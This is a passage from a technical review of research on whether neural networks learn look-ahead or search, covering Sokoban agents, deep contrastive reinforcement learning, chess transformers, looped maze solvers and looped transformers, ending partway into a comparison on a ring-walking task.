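It is less clear that the network searches for complete solutions. A conventional Sokoban program explores sequences of whole positions, so it can detect when moving one box will undo progress on another. DRC(3,3) builds routes for separate boxes on a shared map. It usually handles conflicts between them, but in one level it pushed a box onto a target, removed it to make room for a second box, and kept swapping the two. A search through whole positions would detect that these positions were repeating.

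The detailed account of backtracking and competition also covers only DRC(3,3). Bush and colleagues found plans in networks with other numbers of layers and ticks, but no one has shown that larger agents compare more routes or search further ahead than smaller ones.

### Carrying a plan forward instead of adding layers

Ticks and memory both let a network apply its layers more times before an important push. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of memory by using agents that make only one pass through their layers per move. One group carries its internal state from move to move, and the other resets it before each move.

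Every agent within a budget uses about the same amount of computation per move. The researchers estimate it as

W ≈ L × E × C(d)

where L is the number of layers, E is the number of "experts" in each layer, d is the width of an expert and C(d) is the cost of running one. An expert here is a ConvLSTM block that runs side by side with the others in its layer, and the layer combines their outputs. Since doubling the width roughly quadruples the cost, one layer of width 128 costs about as much as four layers of width 64 or 16 layers of width 32. These three networks all fit the small budget, with one expert per layer.

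The table shows the percentage of 1,000 new unfiltered levels solved after 50 million moves of training, averaged over three seeds. For each depth, Anokhin and colleagues tested the combination of experts and width that had the highest reward in training.

| Layers | Small budget, state carried | Small, state reset | Medium, carried | Medium, reset | Large, carried | Large, reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
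| 1 | 86.0 | 3.2 | 93.2 | 3.9 | 96.2 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 91.9 | 30.5 | 96.2 | 39.0 | 98.5 | 52.9 |
| 4 | 92.7 | 59.6 | 96.7 | 68.9 | 98.7 | 78.5 |
| 8 | 86.1 | 74.6 | 93.4 | 86.7 | 95.7 | 92.0 |
| 16 | 79.0 | 73.2 | 88.7 | 84.1 | 88.6 | 93.0 |

Agents that carry their state gain little or nothing beyond two to four layers. Agents that reset it need at least eight, and with the largest budget they still improve slightly at 16. A one-layer agent with no memory solves almost nothing, presumably because a single layer combines information only from nearby squares.

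The agents with memory get worse beyond four layers. The paper's summary graph doesn't show this decline because it plots, for each depth, the best result at that depth or any smaller one. Under a fixed budget, some of the decline could come from narrower layers or fewer experts. But two networks in the table, one from the small budget and one from the medium, differ only in depth, with one expert of width 64 per layer. Going from four layers to 16 lowered the success rate from 92.7% to 88.7% when the agent carried its state, and raised it from 59.6% to 84.1% when it did not.

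The 16-layer agent could presumably represent whatever the four-layer agent does, with its extra layers passing information along almost unchanged. The decline therefore suggests a problem in training. Training traces each weight's effect back over 20 moves, or through 320 successive layers for the deeper agent and 80 for the shallower one. Anokhin and colleagues acknowledge that this may make deep recurrent agents harder to train.

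Larger budgets helped at almost every depth. With four layers and a carried state, the success rate rose from 92.7% with the small budget to 98.7% with the large one. Wider layers and more experts therefore improved play, but these experiments did not test whether these changes made search more likely.

The researchers compared the plans of two large-budget agents, one with two layers and one with four, to see how memory makes up for missing layers. They trained probes to predict which way the player would move on each square. They set each probe's threshold so that about 93% of its predictions were correct, then measured how many of the player's future movements it identified. The four-layer agent started with a more complete plan, but the two-layer agent caught up within a few moves, and the two solved almost the same share of levels. In a similar comparison between one layer and eight,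 the difference shrank but did not quite disappear.

This works in Sokoban because the player can often walk around for a few moves without doing harm. If the first move had to be right, the shallower agent would have no time to catch up.

Whether fewer layers work better may also depend on how long training lasts. In the 2019 experiments, the nine-layer DRC(9,1) learned slowly and overtook DRC(3,3) only later in a run of a billion moves on medium levels. Anokhin and colleagues stopped after 50 million moves and tested only unfiltered levels, so their deeper agents may not have had enough training, or hard enough levels, to show a similar advantage.

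## Feed-forward networks that play better as they grow

A feed-forward network sends its input through its layers once and carries nothing over to the next decision. In Sokoban, a feed-forward ResNet needed far more training than a smaller network with memory. But feed-forward networks have improved greatly with size in simulated robot control and chess. These are the strongest positive results for scale in this kind of network.

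Such gains have two possible explanations. Larger networks may store better evaluations in their weights. These are learned judgements of how good a move is, and the network can apply them without working out what happens next, as a chess player does when keeping the pawns in front of the king because that is usually safe. Larger networks may also develop look-ahead, meaning that they represent particular future moves and use them to choose the present one. (This is different from the lookahead of a graph, which measures how hard a problem is.) A player looks ahead when giving up a knight because the rook can then deliver checkmate. Following a single line of moves is not yet search, which compares several.

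### Contrastive reinforcement learning

In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots to reach goals. A four-legged "ant" and a humanoid had to get to a given place, sometimes through a maze, and a robot arm had to move objects. Each attempt lasted 1,000 time steps, and the score was the number of steps spent near the goal.

The training method, contrastive reinforcement learning, teaches a "critic" to match the robot's actions with the places it later reached. Suppose the ant moves a leg and reaches a certain corner 40 steps later. The algorithm mixes that corner with places the ant reached in other attempts, and trains the critic to pick out the place that followed the leg movement. Even an attempt that misses its goal provides useful examples.

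The critic consists of two networks. One turns the current state s and action a into a vector φ(s, a), and the other turns a goal g into a vector ψ(g). The score is higher when the two vectors are closer together:

f(s, a, g) = −‖φ(s, a) − ψ(g)‖

(The published formula lacks the minus sign, but the method only works with it.) For example i in a batch, the training loss is

−log [ exp f(sᵢ, aᵢ, gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp f(sᵢ, aᵢ, gⱼ) ]

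where gᵢ is a state the robot really reached later and the other gⱼ come from other attempts. The loss is small when the true future state scores well above the rest. A third network, the actor, learns to output actions that the critic scores highly for the current goal. After training, the actor chooses each action in a single pass.

### From 4 layers to 1,024

Reinforcement learning on tasks like these typically uses networks of 2 to 5 layers. Wang and colleagues deepened the actor and both critic networks together. The table shows the average number of steps the agent spent near the goal.

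| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm Binpick Hard | 38 | 219 | 5.7 |
| Arm Push Easy | 308 | 762 | 2.5 |
| Arm Push Hard | 171 | 410 | 2.4 |
| Ant U4-Maze | 11.4 | 286 | 25 |
| Ant U5-Maze | 0.97 | 61 | 63 |
| Ant Big Maze | 61 | 441 | 7.3 |
| Ant Hardest Maze | 215 | 387 | 1.8 |
| Humanoid (no maze) | 12.6 | 649 | 52 |
| Humanoid U-Maze | 3.2 | 159 | 50 |
| Humanoid Big Maze | 0.06 | 59 | 1,051 |

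The main claim is a 2- to 50-fold gain, but the ratios depend heavily on the starting score. Humanoid Big Maze has by far the largest ratio because the 4-layer agent almost never reached the goal. Ant Hardest Maze has the smallest ratio, but its score rose by 172 steps, more than the score on Humanoid U-Maze did.

Scores often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising smoothly. On Ant Big Maze, the jump came at 8 layers. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the goal. It first walked there upright at 16 layers. On Humanoid U-Maze, where a wall blocks the direct path, the score jumped at 64 layers, although the robot still struggled and fell. With 256 layers, it learned to vault the wall. These new behaviours are largely movement skills, and vaulting a wall does not require comparing routes around it.

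On that task, scores kept rising up to 1,024 layers. Only the critic networks were that deep. The actor's loss exploded early in training, so the researchers kept the actor at 512 layers. Training with 1,024 layers took 134 hours, compared with about 3 hours for 4 layers.

Depth also helped more than width. Widening a 4-layer network, up to a width of 2,048, improved its scores, but an 8-layer network of width 256 scored higher on all three tasks tested, with about a thirtieth as many weights in its layers. The width-only sweeps by Saparov and colleagues could not have detected the benefit of depth.

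### What made the depth trainable

Wang and colleagues combined three existing techniques: residual connections, layer normalization and the Swish activation function. The residual connections, which the Sokoban ResNet also has, here skip over blocks of four layers. Each block only has to learn a correction to its input, and the training signal can bypass it to reach earlier blocks. Layer normalization keeps the numbers inside the network within a standard range. After each normalization, the network applies Swish, a smooth function, instead of the more common ReLU, which sets all negative values to zero. Removing layer normalization or replacing Swish with ReLU made deep networks much less effective.

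The training method also mattered. SAC and TD3, two standard algorithms that adjust each estimate of future reward towards the next estimate, did not improve with more than 4 layers. Even contrastive learning gained little from depth when the agents learned from a fixed set of recordings. On two of three such tasks, going from 4 to 64 layers sharply lowered the score.

This suggests that deep networks help partly by gathering better experience. To test this, Wang and colleagues let one network, the "collector", control the robot while a deep and a shallow network learned only from its recordings. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did poorly when it was shallow. The scores in the table therefore reflect both the deeper agents' ability to learn more from the same data and the better data they collected.

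Some of the tasks do not need a deep network. On the two humanoid mazes, SAC with a network of ordinary size did about as well as the 64-layer contrastive agent, and it trained for 3 and 9 hours rather than roughly 50.

### What the deeper networks learned about mazes

In Ant U4-Maze, the ant must first walk away from the goal to get around a wall. Wang and colleagues mapped the critic's scores across the maze. The 4-layer critic gave high scores to places that were close to the goal in a straight line, even with a wall in between. The 64-layer critic's scores were highest at the goal and decreased gradually back along the corridor leading to it.

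This is a much better evaluation, but an ant can follow it by moving towards higher scores, without considering any route. The network also seems to store the maze in its weights, because the humanoid's observation contains 268 numbers with or without a maze and so apparently does not describe the walls. Comparing two vectors replaces tracing a path, as it does with the coordinates that networks can learn for a fixed grid.

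In a harder test, the ant trained in a U-shaped maze only on start and goal positions at most 3 units apart, then had to reach more distant goals on the far side of the wall. The 4-layer network reached only the easiest goal, 4 units away. The 16-layer network had moderate success, and the 64-layer network sometimes reached the hardest goal. The deeper networks had evidently combined short trips into longer ones, which researchers call stitching.

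Stitching is closer to planning, but it can happen during training. If the critic's vectors for A and B are close together, and so are those for B and C, then the vectors for A and C may also be fairly close. The ant can then head from A to C without representing B as an intermediate step.

Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, studied stitching on a small grid where an agent picks up boxes and carries them to targets. In one test, agents trained on moving boxes between neighbouring quarters of the grid and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. In another, they trained with some boxes already on their targets and then had to start with none there. Enlarging the critic improved performance on the new problems more than switching between the two main families of training algorithm.

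However, success in the diagonal test fell quickly as the number of boxes grew. An agent may leave one box halfway and carry another to the goal, producing an arrangement that never occurred in training. Its stored evaluations may be unreliable for such arrangements, while an agent that could work out the consequences of its moves should cope better.

### Shallower networks with the same scores

Later experiments confirm that depth helps, but several reach similar scores with far fewer layers. *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which a fall or other failure ends the attempt. It shows that the original method overrates actions that soon lead to failure, because the method gives a short future as much total weight as a long one. The paper's correction adds an estimate of how likely the robot is to survive.

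With the correction, scores on the easier ant tasks often levelled off at 8 to 16 layers, while scores on Humanoid U-Maze kept improving up to 256 layers. But the corrected 8-layer network matched or beat the original method's 64-layer network on every task in the comparison. Li and colleagues had modified the tasks to make falls more likely, for example by reducing friction, so the correction may matter less on the original tasks.

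*Three Steps at a Time* (2026) trains the critic on sequences of three actions instead of single ones. On Ant Hardest Maze, a 2-layer network trained this way performed comparably to an ordinary 16-layer one, although extra depth still helped. In *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026), the critic predicts when the robot will reach the goal and stay there. With 32 layers, this method scored 2 to 8 times as high as the 64-layer contrastive agents on long locomotion tasks. *ANCRe* (2026) also finds that standard residual networks underuse their extra layers, and improves performance by changing the skip connections.

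The critical depths therefore depend partly on the training method. With a better training signal, a network with an eighth of the layers did equally well, which should not happen if the maze required a fixed number of sequential planning steps. Depth may have helped these agents mainly by making good evaluations easier to learn.

### Chess without a search program

Chess allows a cleaner comparison of network sizes because every network can learn from the same data. Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, examines many future positions before it moves. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested how well a transformer could learn to predict Stockfish's evaluations in a single pass.

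"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. The transformer received a position and one move, and predicted which of 128 ranges the estimate fell into. To play, a program ran the transformer on every legal move and picked the one with the highest predicted value. This comparison of legal moves was programmed by hand, and any further look-ahead had to happen inside the network.

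| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per move | 2711 | 99.8% |

Increasing the number of parameters thirtyfold closed 40% of the gap in Elo, a rating of playing strength, between the smallest network and Stockfish. The largest network is still 412 Elo points below Stockfish, so Stockfish should score about 91% against it. In fast games against humans on Lichess, the largest network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level.

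Memorising positions cannot explain these results, since only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training data. But this does not show that the networks look ahead, because learned evaluations can also generalise to new positions.

Extra parameters helped only with enough data. When Ruoss and colleagues trained on 10,000 games, networks with 7 million parameters or more began to overfit. With 100,000 or 1 million games, the overfitting disappeared and larger networks generally did better.

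Ruoss and colleagues also varied depth while keeping the number of parameters fixed. Networks with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 55%, 41%, 80%, 81% and 80% of puzzles. They suggest that deeper networks might carry out more steps of a search-like calculation. The jump at 8 layers fits this idea, but the network could also just be evaluating positions better. The levelling off after 8 layers is ambiguous too, because a deeper network with the same number of parameters has to be narrower.

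The transformer sometimes switched between different ways of winning, as if it had no plan, and could even fail to win from a winning position. This is weak evidence against look-ahead, because the training data gave every forced checkmate the same value of 100%, so the network wasn't trained to prefer mate in three to mate in five.

### Future moves inside a chess network

More direct evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, an engine that normally combines a network with a search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the network alone, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. They chose 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker version did not, then replaced its internal activity on one square with activity from a slightly altered position. The effect was unusually large when they did this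 on the square where the player's second move would land, equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. A simple probe could also identify that second move with 92% accuracy. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found weaker signs of look-ahead up to the seventh move, counting both players' moves. Cruz also studied 609 positions with two lines that were about equally good. Disrupting the later move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other. This suggests that the network compares the two lines, although Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

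In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) identified the internal features that most affected each candidate move in a newer Leela network. The features for the two leading moves overlapped by only about 7%, so the network seems to evaluate them largely in parallel. However, Leela computes each move's score from the squares where the move starts and ends, so some separation would be likely even without look-ahead, which weakens this as evidence of search.

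Look-ahead and stored preferences can also conflict. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out Leela's top-ranked move after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not at the final one. The network still represented the later moves of the correct line, and disrupting those representations still affected its output.

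Most of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and Leela usually chose a quieter move. When Sandmann and colleagues reduced the network's weighting of the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. A learned preference for safe play had apparently outweighed the result of look-ahead, so a wrong move does not show that a network failed to look ahead.

### Telling the two readings apart

Better play by larger networks is consistent with both learned look-ahead and better stored evaluations. Researchers can distinguish between the two by using problems where stored evaluations favor the wrong move, such as unusual sacrifices or mazes with unfamiliar walls. They can also edit the network's representation of a future move and see whether its present choice changes. To show that scale produces look-ahead, they would have to repeat such tests on networks of several sizes.

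None of these studies does all of this. Wang and colleagues varied depth and tested unfamiliar pairs of start and goal, but they kept the walls the same and did not edit representations of future actions. Ruoss and colleagues varied size and data but measured only predictions and play. Jenner and colleagues, Cruz, and Sandmann and colleagues made the necessary interventions, but only on one size of network. Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that the weaker Leela network failed, so its failure cannot show that look-ahead grows with size.

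The missing experiment looks feasible. Ruoss and colleagues released their networks' weights, and each square of the board has its own token, as in Leela. Researchers could disrupt the representations of future moves in the networks with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters, using the same puzzles. If the larger networks depended more on those representations, that would support the idea that scale builds look-ahead. If they played better without depending on them more, the likelier explanation would be better stored evaluations.

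## Maze solvers run for more iterations than they were trained on

Unlike a feed-forward network, a recurrent network can run for more iterations than it was trained on. Researchers train one on small mazes with a fixed number of iterations, freeze its weights, then test it on larger mazes with more iterations. The network should fail if it learned a rule that depends on the size of the training mazes, but it should keep working if it learned a procedure that makes a little progress on each iteration, such as following every corridor one square further.

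An ordinary network cannot be tested this way because its number of layers is fixed, even if it is convolutional and can process larger pictures.

### From easy problems to harder ones

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues introduced the test in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), using three tasks. In the maze task, the network receives a picture of a maze with the start and end marked, and must colour in the path between them. In the prefix-sum task, it takes a string of bits and outputs, at each position, whether the number of 1s so far is odd, so the string 1011 gives 1101. In the chess task, it marks the best move in a puzzle. Networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes could solve 13 × 13 mazes by running for more iterations, and networks trained on 32-bit strings could handle strings of up to 48 bits.

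*End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with wider and deeper networks. The recurrent network ran a block of four convolutional layers 30 times per input in training. The feed-forward network had the same effective depth but separate weights for every block. Both solved more than 99% of new mazes and strings that were the same size as those in training.

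The difference appeared on harder problems. An answer counted only if every pixel or bit was right. On 13 × 13 mazes, the recurrent network solved 85.6% after 40 iterations, while the feed-forward network solved 38.2%. On 48-bit strings, the recurrent network got the right answer for 94.6% after 42 iterations, and the feed-forward network for 27.2%. On chess puzzles harder than those in training, the recurrent network solved 78.8% after 32 iterations, and the feed-forward network solved 61.2%.

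Extra iterations explain only part of this advantage. With a different training loss, the recurrent network got 97.7% of the 48-bit strings right after 27 iterations, fewer than the 30 it could use in training. Reusing one block seems to push the network towards learning a step that works on strings of any length.

### Overthinking, recall and a loss that discourages counting

Running these early networks for too long destroyed their answers. Accuracy rose to a peak and then fell as the iterations continued, which Bansal and colleagues call "overthinking". It happened even on strings shorter than those in training, so difficult problems were not the only cause. On 59 × 59 mazes, the networks solved nothing at any number of iterations. (Too many thinking steps also hurt the Sokoban network, but only slightly.)

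The original design shows the maze to the network only once. After that, the internal state has to hold both the maze and the partial solution, and errors in either can build up as the block processes its own output hundreds of times. Bansal and colleagues therefore fed the input back in at every iteration, which they call "recall". If φₙ is the state after n iterations, x the maze and r the repeated block, the update changes from φₙ₊₁ = r(φₙ) to

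φₙ₊₁ = r(φₙ, x)

They also changed the loss. For part of it, the algorithm picks two random numbers, n and k, that add up to at most 30. It runs the network for n iterations without training on them, then trains it to reach the solution in k more. With n = 12 and k = 7, for example, only iterations 13 to 19 affect the weights. Because the starting point varies, training no longer rewards behaviour that depends on the iteration number, such as a special finishing step at iteration 30.

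The table shows each recurrent network's peak accuracy on harder problems, with the number of iterations at the peak in brackets.

| Network | 512-bit strings | 59 × 59 mazes | Harder chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% | 78.8% (32) |
| New loss | 11.3% (171) | 0% | 82.3% (43) |
| Recall | 96.2% (466) | 82.7% (999) | 82.1% (29) |
| Recall and new loss | 97.1% (237) | 97.3% (984) | 82.7% (57) |

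These averages leave out networks that failed to reach 99% accuracy in training, including about half of the chess networks and a fifth of the maze networks with recall. They therefore measure how well a successfully trained network extrapolates, not how often training succeeds.

The best maze networks extrapolated much further, solving 74 of 100 mazes measuring 201 × 201. In each of another 20, they got only one of 166,464 pixels wrong. Bansal and colleagues also show one network solving an 801 × 801 maze in 20,000 iterations, equivalent to about 100,000 layers.

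Accuracy on chess puzzles improved much less. Recall and the new loss stopped accuracy from falling after about 70 iterations, but on the hardest puzzles it seemed to level off for all the networks. The reason may be that a larger maze only requires more repetitions of the same step, while a harder chess puzzle requires a different kind of reasoning.

### Disturbing a solution in progress

Bansal and colleagues tested whether the networks were following a fixed sequence of stages by changing their internal state while they worked on 13 × 13 mazes. They added random noise, set the whole state to zero, or replaced it with the state reached after 50 iterations on a different maze. The table gives the average number of iterations needed to reach the solution, with peak accuracy in brackets.

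| Network | Undisturbed | Noise | Zeros | State from another maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.7 (87%) | never (0%) | never (0%) | never (0%) |
| Recall | 23.5 (100%) | 35.7 (100%) | 35.0 (96%) | 33.9 (97%) |
| Recall and new loss | 22.1 (100%) | 25.1 (100%) | 22.5 (100%) | 28.8 (100%) |

The original network was bound to fail when its state was erased or replaced, because that state was its only record of the maze. The other two networks recovered, which suggests that each iteration uses the maze to correct the current state, whatever that state contains. The networks with recall also corrected their paths within a few iterations when the researchers moved the end of the maze two steps closer to the start after 50 iterations.

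### Path independence

*Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) proposes path independence as a general explanation for why some networks benefit from extra iterations. A network is path-independent if, for a given input, it settles into the same long-run behaviour from any starting state. The rule x → (x + 1)/2 has this property, because each step halves the distance to 1, so more steps bring any starting number closer to 1. The rule x → x + 1 does not, because it never settles, and its result depends on the starting number and the number of steps.

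They measured this by running a network on several problems, swapping the final states between problems, and running it again from the swapped states. The score is the average similarity between each problem's old and new final states, with a maximum of 1. On 13 × 13 mazes, a network that scored 1.00 solved every maze, and one that scored 0.32 solved 87.1%. The researchers then searched for starting states that would make each network fail. From these states, the first network still solved every maze and the second solved none.

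This correlation could have had another cause, so Anil and colleagues also changed path independence directly. They retrained 12 prefix-sum networks, starting half of the examples from random noise, and both path independence and accuracy improved. Penalising the networks for reaching similar final states lowered both.

A network can solve a maze without settling on one state. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) found that the network from Bansal and colleagues usually ended up alternating between two states, even when its answer was right. The network from Anil and colleagues always settled on one state, but it was less accurate on the largest mazes. Path independence does not guarantee a correct answer, because a network can reach the same wrong answer from every starting state.

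### Width and luck

Wider networks extrapolated better in some of these experiments. Bansal and colleagues found that accuracy on 512-bit strings rose with width up to about 400, then levelled off. In *Rethinking Deep Thinking*, Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2024) trained 30 networks with recall at a width of 32, and only two exceeded 90% accuracy. Larger networks seem to have learned a repeatable procedure more readily in these cases.

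However, narrow networks could learn it too once training was more stable. Bear and colleagues redesigned the repeated block as a contraction, which means that it always brings two different states closer together:

‖r(φ, x) − r(φ′, x)‖ ≤ K‖φ − φ′‖, with K < 1

Repeatedly applying a contraction converges to its one fixed point from any starting state, so the network is path-independent by design. With this constraint and a few smaller changes, 28 of the 30 networks exceeded 90%, still at a width of 32. The extra width had apparently made training more reliable but was not needed to represent the procedure.

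The same design did poorly when many solutions were possible and the network had to find a good one. Bear and colleagues trained it to find short round trips through 15 cities. Its trips averaged 3.99 in length, compared with 7.5 for random trips and 2.85 for the simple rule of always going to the nearest unvisited city.

Luck also matters for looped transformers. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) reports that some training runs on binary addition produced networks that worked on much longer numbers than any in training, while others produced ones that failed just past the training length.

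### Filling dead ends

The original training mazes had no loops, so only one path connected any two points. A network can solve such mazes of any size without comparing routes, by repeatedly filling in every open square that has exactly one open neighbour, except the start and the goal, until no dead ends remain.

Suppose the correct path is S–a–b–c–G, with one side corridor from a to d and another from c through f to e. In the first round, the rule fills d and e because they are dead ends. This makes f a dead end, so the rule fills it in the second round, leaving only the correct path.

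Each round of dead-end filling uses information only from neighbouring squares, which suits a convolutional network. Larger mazes have longer side corridors, so they need more rounds of the same rule. This explains why extra iterations help on larger mazes. Dead-end filling is an exact algorithm for mazes without loops, but it isn't search in the sense of generating and comparing plans.

Now suppose we open the wall between d and e. There are then two routes from a to c, a short one through b and a long one through d, e and f. No square is a dead end any more, so the rule fills no squares and marks both routes.

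In early 2023, a researcher at the safety organisation FAR AI trained a network of the kind Bansal and colleagues had designed, and plotted its output after each of 40 iterations on a 33 × 33 maze. The post, *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, describes negative values spreading from the dead ends and stopping at each junction until they had filled all but one of its branches. tilmanr and colleagues described the same rule that year.

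Knutson and colleagues tested this explanation on a much larger scale. They used the trained networks from Bansal and colleagues and from Anil and colleagues, and first varied only maze size. With 3,000 iterations, the network from Bansal and colleagues solved all 100 test mazes at every size up to 99 × 99. The network seemed to have learned a general maze algorithm when tested only on maze size.

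Adding loops to the mazes quickly lowered the maze solver's accuracy, and running it for more than 30 iterations did not help. Its output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time across 143,000 mazes of various sizes and numbers of loops, and it made the same mistakes, leaving loops in the answer.

In the training mazes, the start was always at a dead end. When Knutson and colleagues allowed the start to have several openings, accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72% for Bansal and colleagues' network and to 94% for Anil and colleagues' network. Dead-end filling would have solved these mazes, so the networks had learned at most an approximation of it.

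Knutson and colleagues then trained new networks on 9 × 9 mazes with some loops. Opening each wall with a probability of 1% sharply raised overall accuracy, but the networks got worse at extrapolating to larger mazes, and the researchers could not match their behaviour to any known algorithm. The strong extrapolation therefore depended on training mazes with only one route, and the evidence for a repeatable procedure was much weaker when the network had to choose between routes.

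Knutson and colleagues suggest that the failures may be goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. But the network may have no goal, only a rule that gave the shortest path on every training maze. The FAR AI post calls the network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but says its range of goals is too narrow to teach much about more capable mesa-optimizers.

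### Why extra loops can create false connections

Even a block that has learned to spread information correctly can fail if it runs for too long. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, from October 2026, proves this for a simplified looped transformer that decides which pairs of vertices in a graph have a path between them, where extra loops help only within a limited range.

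The network's state H is a table with one row and one column per vertex, and larger entries indicate a stronger connection. It starts as a table P, in which each vertex is linked only to itself and its neighbours. Each loop triples the number of steps over which information has spread, but training also introduces a small bias:

H_t = E + γ^((3^t − 1)/2) × (P^(3^t) − E)

Here t is the number of loops, N is the number of vertices, and E is a table in which every entry is 1/N, which represents all pairs of vertices as equally connected. If γ is 1, E cancels out and the network only spreads information along the graph. If γ is less than 1, every loop also moves the state closer to E.

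Training settles on a value slightly below 1. After the K loops used in training, information has not spread quite evenly within each connected group of vertices, and the remaining unevenness adds to the loss. Moving the state a little towards E reduces this error, although it also blurs the boundaries between groups. The best compromise is

γ = (1 + δ/κ)^(−2/(3^K − 1))

where δ measures the remaining error and κ is the average number of groups minus one. The bias is tiny after K loops, but the exponent on γ roughly triples with each further loop.

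In the paper's main example, the network trains with three loops on eight separate paths of four vertices each, then faces two separate paths of 16 vertices. The formula gives γ ≈ 0.99998. The network reports a connection when a score calculated from H exceeds 0.5, and the formula gives these scores:

| Loops | Two ends of the same path | Two vertices on different paths |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
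| 6 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 11 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

With four loops, the network misses the connection between the ends of a path, and with six it gets every answer right. With 11, it classifies every pair of vertices as connected, including pairs on different paths.

Training with more loops widens the window because it leaves less error for γ to compensate for. On graphs of 8,192 vertices, a network trained on 34-vertex paths could solve paths of up to 56 vertices with five training loops, 245 with six, and 4,096, the longest tested, with seven.

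But training with more loops is harder. When each network had the same training compute and started from γ ≈ 0.96, the one with four loops solved the hardest graphs. With ten times as much compute, the six-loop network did equally well, but the eight-loop network still did no better than an untrained one. Training worked for all three loop counts when it started closer to γ = 1, although such a network already solves some hard graphs before training.

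The upper limit may be specific to this design, which receives the graph only at the start. Anil and colleagues note that a path-independent network that cannot reread its input must eventually lose all information about it, and here the state approaches E for every graph. Recall, which supplies the input again at every iteration, might therefore remove the limit, but the paper does not test this.

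Stability also doesn't guarantee that extra loops help. *dLoop* (2026) describes a language model trained with up to three extra loops. Its accuracy on a set of school maths problems peaked at 79.2% with two extra loops and was about 78% with three, four and five.

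## Looped and ordinary transformers compared at equal depth

A looped network gains depth without gaining weights, so extra depth alone might explain why looping helps. Researchers can test this by comparing the looped network with an untied network of the same effective depth and width. The untied network can represent essentially anything the looped one can, because its blocks could all have the same weights. If the looped network still does better, the reason must lie in training.

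### The claim that depth is enough

Saunshi and colleagues argue that many reasoning problems need depth but not many parameters, so a looped network should nearly match an untied one of equal effective depth. They tested both kinds of network on addition, the k-hop task with 32 hops through a string of 256 letters, and symbolic arithmetic problems in which each line defines one quantity in terms of others. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

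| Task | One layer, run once | The same layer, looped | Untied layers, equal effective depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 hops (effective depth 6) | 49.0 | 99.5 | 99.6 |
| Arithmetic (effective depth 8) | 24.5 | 73.2 | 73.2 |

These results and the earlier one on addition fit the claim. But for addition, the researchers kept the best of three seeds because they wanted to know what each design could express, so the addition scores don't show how often training succeeds.

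They also proved that a single looped layer can simulate an untied network of any depth. If that network has R different layers, the looped layer needs about R times as many attention heads and a feed-forward part about R times as wide. Looping therefore saves weights only when the solution repeats the same few steps, as following a path does.

Results are less clear for language models. Saunshi and colleagues trained an ordinary 24-layer model with about a billion parameters and compared it with a model that looped 4 layers 6 times, and so had a sixth of the layer weights. The looped model was worse at predicting text and recalling facts, but it scored 56.9% on tests called "reasoning primitives", against 47.5% for the ordinary model. They had tuned the learning rate on the ordinary model, so the comparison did not favour looping.

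But nearly all of that gain comes from questions that require no chain of steps. In the easiest ones, the model reads "a=1, b=2, c=6" and has to give the value of b. The looped model averaged about 89% on these and the untied model about 72%. When one variable was defined through another, so the model had to follow a link, the looped model averaged 25% and the untied model 23%.

Another of their experiments separates the effect of shared weights from that of depth more cleanly. They trained the 24-layer untied model again with a penalty that pushed the weights of each block of four layers towards those of the next. Depth, parameter count and the quality of text prediction stayed the same, but accuracy on mathematical word problems rose from 29.3% to 36.4%. Similar layers seem to help with some problems even when they save no parameters.

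### Following a path around a ring

Sesodia and colleagues made the most detailed comparison on a task with known intermediate steps. Each prompt lists the 16 edges of a ring in random order, then gives a start vertex and a number of hops, H. If the edges include 3 → 11, 11 → 6, 6 → 2 and 2 → 9, the answer for four hops from 3 is 9. The networks trained for 100,000 steps, on single hops at first and on up to 15 hops from step 30,000. The training data did not label the intermediate vertices of a walk. A seed counted as solving the task if it reached 80% accuracy at every number of hops from 1 to 15.

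The main comparison was between a 4-layer block looped 8 times and 32 untied layers of the same width. The table shows how many seeds solved the task.

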